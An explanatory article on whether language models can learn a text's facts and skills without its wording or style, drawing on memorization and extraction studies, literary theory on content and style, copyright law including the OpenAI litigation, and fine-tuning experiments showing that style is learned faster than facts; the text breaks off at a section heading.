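# Training language models to learn facts and skills from a text without its style

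## What a model can take from a text: facts, skills, wording and style

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and by picking one word after another it produces answers, stories and code. It gets its abilities from training, in which developers run it on a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit that text well. Anything in the text can affect the weights, including the facts it reports, the methods it explains, its wording and its author's style. Researchers have studied in several ways whether a model can learn the facts and methods without the wording and style.

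Content is what a text says, which stays the same in every rewording that preserves its meaning. Style is how the text says it, through the word choice, syntax, rhythm, tone and arrangement that recur across a writer's texts. Wording is narrower than style, and refers only to the particular sequence of words in one text.

### The training objective

Models handle text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors in language models, gives the standard objective in one line:

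$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is a text from the training collection $\mathcal{D}$, $x_i$ is its $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ is everything before that token, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. $P$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is close to zero when the probability is close to 1 and large when the probability is tiny. Training changes the weights to lower the average penalty, which is called the loss.

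An invented passage by an invented bridge-builder shows what this rewards:

> Listen. Vessey Bridge went up in 1911 and it went up crooked, crooked by a hand. You want to know whether a beam is sound? Never ask your eyes, those flatterers. Knock. Walk a yard. Knock again. Where the note goes dull, there is your rot.

Suppose a model gives "1911" a probability of 1 in 100. With natural logarithms, the penalty at that token is 4.6. If training raises the probability to one half, the penalty falls to 0.7. The same rise in probability would reduce the penalty equally for "flatterers" or the second "crooked", because the formula has no term for importance. *Power-Law Decay Loss for Large Language Model Finetuning* (2025) criticizes the standard loss for weighting all tokens equally, however common or uninformative they are, so that very frequent tokens can dominate it. Perhaps half a dozen of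 the passage's 46 words convey what it reports about the bridge.

*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) points out that training data neither labels facts nor marks which content is linguistic and which is factual. The model sees sequences in which the two are mixed, and it lowers its loss by whatever means work. Learning style works very well, because knowing the builder's habit of using fragments and doubled words helps the model predict every sentence he or she ever published, whereas knowing the date of Vessey Bridge helps with one token here and a few elsewhere. This is one reason to expect a model to learn style and facts at different speeds.

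Developers use this objective at several stages. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest run, over web pages, books and code. Continued pretraining later applies the same objective to a new collection, such as a company's manuals. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of texts, often pairs of prompts and responses. *SoK*, a survey of memorization by Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), places fine-tuning on such pairs between pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of the model's answers to adjust it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) groups the methods that turn a next-token predictor into a useful tool under "post-training" and the newer label "mid-training". A text can enter at any of these stages, and each stage affects how the finished chatbot writes.

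### Four things to learn from one passage

| What a model could learn | In the builder's passage | Behaviour that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Vessey Bridge dates from 1911 and stands a hand out of true | The model answers "When did Vessey Bridge go up?" without the passage in view |
| A skill | Finding rot by knocking along a beam and listening for a dull note | Given the sounds from a different beam, the model picks out the rotten stretch |
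| The wording | "Never ask your eyes, those flatterers", and the rest in order | Given the opening, the model continues with the builder's own sentences |
| The style | Commands, fragments, doubled words, insults to body parts | The model writes about something else, say boiling an egg, in the same manner |

This division follows the literature fairly closely. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish verbatim text, facts, ideas and algorithms, and writing styles (they also include statistical properties of the training data and the goals that developers train into a model). *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verbatim, factual and stylistic memorization. Memorization is factual when a model's output has the same meaning as a training text but completely different words, and stylistic when the output repeats the text's formatting and favourite phrases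 with a different meaning. The paper adds that models very often learn facts and styles without memorizing verbatim the documents that contained them, so ordinary training can already separate at least the wording from the rest.

None of the behaviours in the table proves that the model learned from this passage. Builders have long sounded timber by knocking on it, so the model may have learned the technique from many other pages. The clean check is to train a second model on the same data minus the passage, or minus every statement of the fact, and see what changes. Hartmann and colleagues describe this counterfactual definition and its drawback, which is that it requires training several models.

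### Verbatim memorization

Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a long stretch of training text word for word or nearly so. The usual measurement goes by the name of discoverable extraction, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) sets out the steps. The tester cuts a training text into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, lets it continue by always taking the most probable token, and counts a success only if the continuation matches the suffix exactly. This yields a yes or a no. A probabilistic version multiplies together the probabilities that the model assigns to the suffix's tokens, which gives the chance $q$ of producing the whole suffix in one attempt. Over $n$ attempts the chance of at least one success is

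$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

and when that chance reaches a chosen level $p$, the text counts as $(n, p)$-discoverable, one of several definitions that *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) collects. A looser one, approximate memorization, accepts near matches. It counts the edits needed to turn the output into the original and divides by the length.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, as the field's minimum length for a match to count as evidence of memorization. Shorter matches may be coincidence, since anyone might write "two cups on the table". The builder's passage is only just long enough to test by that standard, and if a model produced "you want to know whether", that would not show it had memorized the passage.

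*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model completes a passage exactly because the text is predictable rather than memorized. The study used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, and compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data with 5,000 comparable passages from entries dated after the data ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model exactly completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictability. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

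Their work on books is more directly relevant to style. For each of four books in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1, they scored a later book by the same author as a control. The two books share the author's style, so the model's general knowledge of that style should raise the control's probabilities too. Probabilities above the control's are therefore good evidence that the model memorized the words themselves. By this measure, the 70-billion-parameter model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. Much of the memorized text could never be extracted in practice. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, the model would reproduce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim. Cooper and colleagues propose to keep the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes both the comparison with the control and the test of whether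 it can be extracted in practice.

### Fact recall and skills

Fact recall means answering questions about a source from the model's weights, without seeing the source. A model can recall a fact correctly and still be poor at using it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on repetitions of one sentence stating a fact with training on restatements, questions and answers, and implications of the fact. After repetition alone, models could recall the fact and answer paraphrased questions, but did much worse when they had to apply it, combine it with other information or reason about what would follow if it were different. Varied examples narrowed the gap to 3 or 4 percentage points, while more repetition brought no consistent improvement. A model trained only on repetition might correctly date Vessey Bridge to 1911 but still get wrong whether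 it is older than a bridge from 1920.

Familiarity with a type of document can also be mistaken for knowledge of its facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated web-like documents about invented events, trained models on some of them and then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Scores rose on questions about the events used in training, and almost as much on questions about events held out of training. They did not rise for a model trained only on ordinary web text. The researchers concluded that they could not cleanly attribute the gain to facts or to style. Their documents may have overlapped more than they intended, but the result shows why a better quiz score is not enough to prove that a model learned the content.

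Skills need yet another kind of test. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish an algorithm that a model can describe as a series of steps from one that it carries out. Reciting "knock, walk a yard, knock again" shows only that the model knows a fact about the procedure. Testing for the skill itself requires cases that the text did not contain.

### Default style and imitation ability

A model's default style is how it writes when nobody asks for a particular style. Its imitation ability is how well it can write in a given style when asked. The phrase "without reproducing its style" could refer to either. It can mean that a model trained on the builder's works still answers questions in its usual voice. It can also mean that the model couldn't write like the builder even if asked, which is a far stronger requirement.

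A formula that Hartmann and colleagues adapt from earlier work makes the difference plain. It treats the model's distribution over texts $y$ as a mixture of the styles of the authors $\phi$ in its training data:

$$p(y) = \sum_{\phi} w_\phi \, p_\phi(y)$$

Each $p_\phi$ is one author's way of writing, and $w_\phi$ is its share in what the model produces. The builder's $w_\phi$ only has to stay small to keep the default style unchanged, but removing the ability to imitate the builder requires that no component resemble the builder at all. A small weight does little to prevent imitation, because under certain technical conditions a long enough prompt can bring out any component in the mixture. Real models are surely messier than this, but it seems right that removing the ability to imitate is harder than preserving the default style.

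*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the source of a single text with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so each company's models have a recognizable default style. It also named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews that were written for a 2020 machine-learning conference and never made public. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen. Some of this accuracy must come from content, since reviewers have favorite topics and rewording a text with AI only partly hid its author. Even so, the results suggest that a model can learn to recognize many writers without writing like any of them.

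Recognizing a style is easier than producing it, and the evidence that models can produce one is mixed. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave models five samples by each of 400 everyday authors and a summary of what to write. The output matched the author's style more closely in news and email than in blogs and forums, and often returned to a generic tone. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, found much the same with product reviewers. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to be an exception, but it had copied whole sentences and phrases from the samples, so its result reflects reused wording and tells us little about style. Both studies used models that have since been superseded.

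Fine-tuning can make a model much better at imitating an author's style. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had models and trained writers imitate celebrated authors in short excerpts. When the models worked from prompts alone, the odds that expert readers would pick the AI's excerpt as truer to the author's style were 0.16 times the odds for the human's. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works, the ratio was 8.16. The median cost was $81 per author, and having more of an author's text to train on did not improve the results. A model may not need earlier exposure to similar work to learn a style. In *Opt-In Art* (2024), an image generator trained only on photographs learned a painter's style from a few examples, about as well as models trained on huge collections of art. If the same is true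 of text, keeping an author out of the training data makes imitation only slightly less convenient.

### Who wants the separation

The most public reason to separate a text's content from its wording and style is copyright, which protects expression but not facts or style as such. In the litigation over OpenAI's training data, OpenAI and Microsoft say that their models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them, while publishers say the companies copy works without a license and make competing products from them. When Hendrix (2026) reported on the case in November, in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, the judge had just admitted 56 outside briefs and had not yet ruled on fair use. Developers facing such claims want models that know the facts in a book but cannot recite it. Organizations have a less public reason, which is that they want a model to learn what their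 documents say and still answer in the house style. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) proposes a method for nearly this case. A model learns a set of documents from synthetic texts, and further training then tries to remove the style while keeping the facts. Other trainers have useful sources written in a style nobody wants. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model pretrained on text with grammar mistakes also made mistakes when answering faulty prompts, and they expect similar problems from poor code and from the hate speech in web crawls.

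These groups do not all need the same thing. An unchanged default style can be enough for an organization with its own house voice and for most trainers with badly written sources, although those training on hate speech may also want the model to be unable to write that way. A novelist who objects to machine-made imitations will want more than an unchanged default style and no copied sentences. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that imitation without copying still bears on fair use because it affects the market for the original books.

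## Whether content and style can be separated in principle

All of these groups, from the novelist to the company with a house voice, assume that a text's content would remain without its style. Literary theorists call this assumption dualism. On this view, a writer has something to say and several ways to say it, and style is the pattern in the writer's choices among them. *Style in Fiction* (1981), Geoffrey Leech and Mick Short's linguistics textbook on literary style, expresses the idea as a sum in which sense plus stylistic value gives total significance. Monists hold that changing how something is said always changes what is said, so different wordings have no shared sense to put into the sum.

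### The argument over synonyms

The best argument for dualism, the view that content and style are separable, comes from Richard Ohmann's "Generative Grammars and the Concept of Literary Style" (1964). Grammarians of the time described complex sentences as simple ones that optional rules had joined, embedded or shortened. Ohmann took a passage from William Faulkner's "The Bear" and undid a few of these rules. The resulting sentences were short and flat, and they reported the same events but no longer sounded like Faulkner. If undoing a few rules removes the style and leaves the content, the two must be distinct.

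These rules sometimes change meaning, though. Noam Chomsky pointed out in 1957 that "everyone in the room knows at least two languages" means something different in the passive. "At least two languages are known by everyone in the room" suggests that everyone knows the same two. Cleanth Brooks made a broader objection in *The Well Wrought Urn* (1947), where he called paraphrase a heresy. He argued that a critic who tries to state a poem's meaning has to keep adding qualifications, and soon needs new metaphors to express them, so the only fully adequate statement is the poem itself. Ohmann may be right about the narrative prose he studied, and Brooks about the poems he chose.

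Both arguments depend on whether true synonyms exist. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1949 that they do not. For example, the phrase "rot that is not decay" describes a kind of rot but not a kind of decay, so the two words are not interchangeable in every context. The same construction works for any pair of words, which makes the difference rather trivial. Still, Goodman reasonably concluded that words can be more or less alike in meaning but never identical.

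Goodman denied in "The Status of Style" (1975) that this refutes dualism. Separating style from content only requires that what people say can vary somewhat independently of how they say it, not that there be two ways of saying exactly the same thing. They plainly can vary this way, since two builders can report nearly the same rot in very different styles, and one builder can write about bridges and boiled eggs in the same style.

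Goodman objected to dualism on the grounds that some of what a writer says belongs to the style. Suppose one historian describes a period through its battles and another through social change. They might write indistinguishable sentences, but the choice of subject is as characteristic of each as any habit of syntax. Goodman therefore defined style as those features of a work's symbolic functioning that are characteristic of an author, period, place or school, and allowed such features to lie in the subject matter. This is a harder problem for anyone training a model than the lack of perfect synonyms. The bridge-builder, for example, notices sounds and distrusts eyes. A rewording that keeps everything the builder reports will keep those preoccupations too, and a reader might recognize the builder by them. The definitions used here count these preoccupations as content, but that is a choice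 about where to divide content from style.

### Content as what survives rewording

A formal definition can make that decision explicit. Let $T$ be a set of permitted rewordings, each of which turns a text $x$ into another text $t(x)$. Content is then the most detailed description $C$ of a text that no permitted rewording changes:

$$C(t(x)) = C(x) \quad \text{for every } t \in T$$

Style is whatever the permitted rewordings can change, and content is whatever they all preserve. This definition doesn't require perfect synonyms, but someone has to choose $T$, the set of permitted rewordings. If the rewordings in $T$ change only vocabulary and syntax, any rewording of "crooked by a hand" has to keep the measurement. If $T$ also allows "slightly crooked", the measurement is no longer content. Enlarging $T$ can only remove things from the content.

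Permitting a rewording when it "preserves the meaning" looks circular, because meaning is the thing to be defined. Requiring only nearly the same meaning causes a different problem, because small changes add up. "Crooked by a hand" can become "clearly crooked", then "crooked", then "imperfect", which also describes a bridge with peeling paint. One way to avoid both problems is to write a list of questions and permit a rewording only if readers of either version would answer every question the same way. The list then defines the content, and people who disagree about the boundary between content and style can argue about particular questions.

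### Why text alone cannot settle the boundary

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that disentanglement without labels is impossible in general. In disentanglement, a program tries to recover the separate factors behind its data, such as the shape and colour of objects in pictures. A learner therefore cannot, in general, find the boundary between content and style from unlabelled text alone, however much of it there is.

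A case with two factors shows the difficulty. Suppose that two independent numbers, $z_1$ for content and $z_2$ for style, determine each item, and that both follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve). Now define two others:

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variables $u$ and $v$ are also independent and standard normal. A process that starts from $u$ and $v$, converts them back to $z_1$ and $z_2$ and then produces the item generates exactly the same data as the original. A learner therefore cannot determine from the data whether the true factors are content and style or two half-and-half mixtures of them. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave that distribution unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old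 one almost everywhere.

The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, and found that the random starting point and the settings often mattered more than the choice of method. Attempts can still succeed under the theorem, but success depends on assumptions or on extra information that the data do not contain.

### Isolating content from reworded pairs

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen et al., 2021) showed how pairs of items can supply the extra information. An augmentation is a deliberate change to a training example, such as cropping or recolouring a photograph. For text, the counterpart would be a rewording.

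1. Content $c$ and style $s$ together determine each item, $x = f(c, s)$.
2. An augmentation changes the style and leaves the content alone, which gives a second item $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$.
3. A program called an encoder, $g$, turns each item into a list of numbers. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

where the first term penalizes different outputs for the two members of a pair. $H$ is entropy, which measures how widely the outputs spread. Without it, the encoder could score perfectly by giving the same output for everything.

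4. Suppose the encoder's output depended on some feature of style. Some pairs would differ in that feature and receive different outputs, so the first term would be above zero. An encoder that ignores style can bring it to exactly zero, so the best encoder ignores style.
5. The entropy term is largest when the outputs fill the available space evenly. The paper proves that a smooth encoder which does this while ignoring style must keep all the different contents apart.

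The best encoder therefore outputs $h(c)$, where $h$ is some invertible function. This output keeps all of the content, possibly in a scrambled form, and does not depend directly on the style.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Content and style must be continuous quantities that can occur in practically any combination. The function $f$ must be smooth and invertible, so that each item has only one possible content and style. Augmentation must leave the content unchanged and change every feature of style at least some of the time. The number of content dimensions must also be known. The theorem allows content to influence style, but then part of the style can be guessed from the content. If the builder wrote in fragments about rotten beams and in full sentences about everything else, one could usually guess the syntax from the topic.

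Text breaks several of these conditions, because words are discrete, an ambiguous sentence has more than one content, and real paraphrases lose information. The theorem is also about an encoder trained with a special objective, whereas a language model is trained to predict tokens. It shows that separation is possible under stated conditions, but does not guarantee that any method of training a chatbot will achieve it.

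Its most useful lesson for text is that the choice of rewordings determines what counts as style. This follows from the assumption that every feature of style changes sometimes. If every rewording of the builder's passage keeps the insult to the eyes, the encoder will keep the insult as content. If some rewordings drop the year, the year will count as style. When developers have a language model rewrite their training texts, the model's instructions and habits determine much of what changes.

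### From a boiling point to a poem

Where we draw the line between content and style matters more for some texts than for others. "Ethanol boils at 78 °C at sea level" keeps its content when it is rewritten as a table row, as a question and answer, or in kelvin. People might disagree about whether a rewording may drop a decimal place, but about little else.

A historian's interpretation is more easily lost when the style is removed. If a historian writes that a government "stumbled" into war, changing the verb to "entered" keeps the event but loses the claim that nobody planned it. A model told to rewrite the passage in neutral language could therefore delete the interpretation when it was meant to change only the tone. Hayden White argued in *Metahistory* (1973) that the arrangement of events also conveys an interpretation, because telling the same events as a tragedy or as a comedy explains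 them differently. An interpretation can still be separated from a historian's prose, but only if the questions that define its content cover causes and blame as well as dates.

Whether a joke's content can be separated from its style depends on the kind of joke. A story about a misunderstanding at a hotel can still be funny in new words and syntax as long as the surprise comes last, so its order is part of its content and most of its vocabulary is not. Almost any rewording ruins a pun. Changing "Time flies like an arrow; fruit flies like a banana" to "time passes quickly, and certain insects enjoy bananas" keeps the information but isn't funny. Poems are often just as hard to reword. A translator may try to keep the metre, the images or the literal sense, and each choice permits different rewordings. There may be no rewording that keeps all three.

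The skill of writing well is the most awkward case, because what the model is supposed to learn is itself a manner of writing. Advice such as "put the new information at the end of the sentence" is ordinary content and can be reworded freely. The skill is different: if someone rewords a well-made essay into clumsy prose, the example of good writing has gone. One remedy is to pair passages on the same subject by many good writers. What they share, perhaps clear order and exact verbs, then counts as content, and the builder's insults count as style. This may well separate craft from personality, but the result depends on who gets onto the list of good writers. It also cannot leave the model's default style entirely alone, since a model that has learned to write better writes differently. (Reasoning raises a milder form of the problem, because a proof has a form as well as a conclusion.)

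### Copyright's version of the line

Courts have made a similar distinction, between ideas and their expression, for well over a century. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the US Supreme Court held that copyright in a book explaining a bookkeeping system did not cover the system itself. The Copyright Act now excludes any idea, procedure, concept, principle or discovery from protection, whatever form an author gives it.

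When an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, idea and expression merge, and copyright protects neither. In *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), a federal appeals court refused to protect the rules of a simple sweepstake because a few people could have copyrighted every sensible wording and so controlled use of the contest itself. By the definition above, the set of permitted rewordings was nearly empty, so wording and content coincided. The same is true of a statement of ethanol's boiling point. A pun or a poem also permits few rewordings, but courts do not conclude that a poem is free to copy. They define its "idea" far more generally, for example as love outlasting beauty, which leaves thousands of other ways to express it. Judge Learned Hand conceded in *Nichols v. Universal* (1930) that a play can be described at ever higher levels of generality and that nobody could fix the level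 at which protection stops.

Copyright law draws a different line from the one between content and style. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) describes how American courts first filter out the unprotected elements of a work and then compare what is left. A news report that mostly conveys facts gets "thin" protection, which stops only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying. A novel gets "thick" protection, and even a thorough rewording can infringe if it reproduces distinctive characters, relationships and narrative structure. Plot and characters are content under the invariance definition, since they survive rewording, yet the law can treat them as protected expression. An author's general manner is style, which the law does not protect. A model that retold a novel's plot in flat prose might therefore face more legal risk than one that wrote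 new stories in the novelist's voice.

Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the OpenAI litigation in New York, has issued rulings consistent with this difference. In 2025 he rejected a claim that summaries infringed news articles, because works that share only facts and ideas are not substantially similar. Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that Stein declined to dismiss book authors' claim that some outputs were substantially similar to their books. One of those outputs was a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*.

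### The filings in the OpenAI case

In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide the main issues without a trial, and in their briefs they disagree about whether copyright protects certain features of language. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) against the book authors, OpenAI argues that it used books only for what copyright doesn't protect, such as linguistic patterns, facts and common idioms. In its brief of the same title against the news publishers, OpenAI says that nobody owns "language, grammar, or style". The book authors reply in Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that training encodes word choice, syntax, turns of phrase and characters, all of which they say are protected.

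The authors' list mixes expression that copyright can protect with style, which nobody owns. The choice and order of words in a particular paragraph can be protected, but a tendency towards short sentences across twenty novels is style. The authors have a stronger argument about why OpenAI wanted books. According to Class Plaintiffs, OpenAI and Microsoft concede that they could have built a working general-purpose model without these authors' works, and they valued books for the quality of the writing. That makes it harder to describe the expression as something OpenAI had to copy to learn the facts, but it does not show that copyright covers the quality OpenAI wanted.

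OpenAI also concedes to the court that nothing in pretraining lets a model distinguish patterns that belong to the language, such as idioms, from patterns that exist because a particular copyrighted work is popular. A much-quoted passage from a novel and "the grass is always greener" both look like common English. The developer has to supply the distinction, and OpenAI lists its methods for doing so: removing duplicates, adjusting training, teaching the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filtering its output.

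The sharpest disagreement is about whether a model that has memorized a text contains a copy of it. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) says the models contain copies of the Times' content. OpenAI maintains in a brief that a model stores no particular excerpt during pretraining, but the same brief describes memorization as the encoding of specific text sequences. OpenAI's two statements are consistent only if "store" means something like keeping a file.

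Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns what users see. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 14 instances of verbatim or nearly verbatim text from the authors' books, all but two 32 words or shorter. A search for the publishers' articles in the same number of conversations found 24 instances. When the authors' expert tried to force the models to continue passages from the books, 0.53% of more than 5.3 million prompts worked, and the longest result was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6% of the novel. OpenAI reports that the plaintiffs' experts in the news cases used over 250 million prompts and extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works.

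These figures are good evidence that ordinary users rarely receive copied text. They are much weaker evidence about what the weights contain, because the conversations came from a product with built-in refusals and a filter, and failing to extract a passage does not prove it is absent.

Scholars disagree about whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it in the legal sense. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argued in 2025 that it is. Haviv and colleagues disagree, because ordinary software can open a PDF and reproduce it exactly, whereas an extraction attack usually needs a determined user who already has part of the text. They compare the weights to an encrypted file for which nobody holds the key, which contains all the information but arguably is not a copy. They would judge a model by its outputs, and point out that even there memorization is a poor guide to infringement.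 A model can memorize a phone number without infringing anything, and can reproduce a protected character without repeating a sentence.

An encrypted file seems a poor comparison for the books that are easiest to extract, but a good one for text that appears only after thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper think American courts applying current law will probably find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy. Courts abroad have split. A Munich court held in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while the English High Court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. American courts had not decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026.

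Stein may not have to decide it either, since the motions are mainly about whether the copying was fair use. Two federal courts in California found in 2025 that training on books was fair use, although the judge in one of them, *Kadrey v. Meta*, warned that a flood of competing machine-written books could change the answer. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the US Department of Justice filed a statement supporting OpenAI on September 3. Kang's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) counts 56 outside briefs, of which 29 back the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither. The Copyright Alliance, which supports the plaintiffs, denies that training serves a transformative purpose. Matthew Sag, a law professor who supports neither party, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew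 Sag* (2026) that technical copying is fair when it conveys no original expression to a new audience and does not significantly harm the market. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported on November 24 that the parties had finished their written arguments and that the court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

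## How ordinary training learns style, facts and skills

In ordinary fine-tuning, models learn the style of their training texts early, with changes to very few weights, and learn the facts later and less reliably. A developer who wants a model to learn the facts in a text without its style has to work against this pattern. A model can also learn to sound like an expert while gaining little of the expert's ability.

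### Measuring a change in style

Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, found a way to measure changes in style and in facts separately. They treat a document $x$ as the result of a topic, some facts and a style, and assume that facts and style are independent once the topic is fixed:

$$p(x) = p(\text{topic})\; p(\text{facts} \mid \text{topic})\; p(\text{style} \mid \text{topic})$$

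Now take two documents with the same topic and facts, $x^A$ in style A and $x^B$ in style B. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the terms for topic and facts, which leaves only the ratio between the styles. Any one pair may be odd, so Zhang and Wu average over $N$ pairs:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{style}_A \mid \text{topic})}{p(\text{style}_B \mid \text{topic})} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i^A) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i^B)$$

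This needs only the ordinary training loss, which is the negative of these log-probabilities. The average loss on the style B texts minus the average loss on the style A texts measures how strongly the model favours A.

Such pairs rarely exist, so Zhang and Wu made them. They took 1,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and had ChatGPT rewrite each one in a casual style and again as rap, telling it to keep all the content and terminology. An abstract about vaccinating kidney-transplant patients became a rap in which the immune response "might not be satisfactory in KTRs, that's the facts". To measure facts, they had ChatGPT replace the biomedical terms with random others, which kept the academic style but made the medical content nonsensical. People who checked 100 rewrites of each kind approved all the style changes and 93 of the factual changes.

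The paper reports how well Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta, predicts each version. It gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so taking logarithms recovers the loss:

| Version of the abstracts | Perplexity | Average loss per token | Log ratio, original to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.66 | 1.73 | |
| Casual | 6.20 | 1.82 | 0.09 |
| Rap | 8.13 | 2.10 | 0.36 |
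| Altered facts | 9.29 | 2.23 | 0.50 |

The log ratio of 0.09 is per token, so if both versions were 100 tokens long, the academic one would be about 9,000 times as probable as the casual one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fine-tuning then lowered the loss on the originals to 1.60 and raised the loss on the casual versions to 1.85. The log ratio would grow from 0.09 to 0.25, and the academic version would be about 70 billion times as probable. The growth matters more than the starting value, which also reflects how natural ChatGPT's rewrites are.

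### What a million abstracts changed

Zhang and Wu fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and two sizes of Llama 2 on up to a million PubMed abstracts. As training went on, academic style became steadily more probable relative to casual style, and even more so relative to rap. The probability of true facts relative to altered ones rose much more slowly. Most of the fall in loss on PubMed came from adapting to the topic and style, and only a small part from learning facts. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that a model is learning the facts in its training texts.

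The models learned the style fastest at the start of a document. In the first ten tokens, they shifted strongly towards academic prose after only 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. This makes sense, because once a text has opened with "So, here's the deal", its style is mostly clear from context. After the hundredth token, where most of a document lies, the preference was much weaker at each token but kept growing with more data. Gains on facts were spread fairly evenly over the text.

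Learning style also took very few weights. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small set of added weights that developers train in place of the full model. Adapters with a few hundredths of one percent as many weights as Llama 2 7B learned topic and style about as well as full fine-tuning did, but with large amounts of training data they fell well behind it on facts. Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, strengthened the bias towards academic style without improving how well the model learned facts. Mixing in some Wikipedia text weakened the bias only slightly.

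The gain in usable knowledge was small. After Llama 2 7B was trained on a million abstracts, its average score on six medical and biological subjects of a standard exam rose from 47.1% to 48.7%.

Style is probably easier to learn for two reasons. It helps the model predict every text in the collection, and the model already learned academic prose in pretraining, so it mostly has to use a familiar style more often. In the mixture of authors' styles described earlier, fine-tuning raises the weight $w_\phi$ of an existing component and hardly needs to build a new one.

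PubMed's style is common to a profession, though, so the experiment does not show how quickly a model learns one writer's habits. Chakrabarty and colleagues succeeded in fine-tuning on single authors, which suggests that this isn't much harder. Zhang and Wu acknowledge that their factors overlap, since technical terms are part of both content and style. They found the same pattern with court opinions, and a weaker shift in style with reviews of car products, which are already casual and varied. They proposed two remedies but did not test them: ignoring the loss on each document's first few tokens, and training a small adapter to absorb the style so that developers can subtract it from the full model.

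A newer study also suggests that models learn style first, though its models changed much more slowly. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight of Alibaba's Qwen models on German medical web pages and tested each at 18 points during training. Another model judged their answers against those of the original models. The resulting preference scores reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and the mix of words in the answers settled at 1.9 billion. Accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions took 3.5 billion. The judge's ratings for clarity and engagement also levelled off early, while those for factual accuracy kept improving. Only six models allowed a direct comparison, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Even the faster changes took hundreds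 of times more text than the shift in the opening tokens of PubMed abstracts.

### From a tone of voice to 4,000 facts

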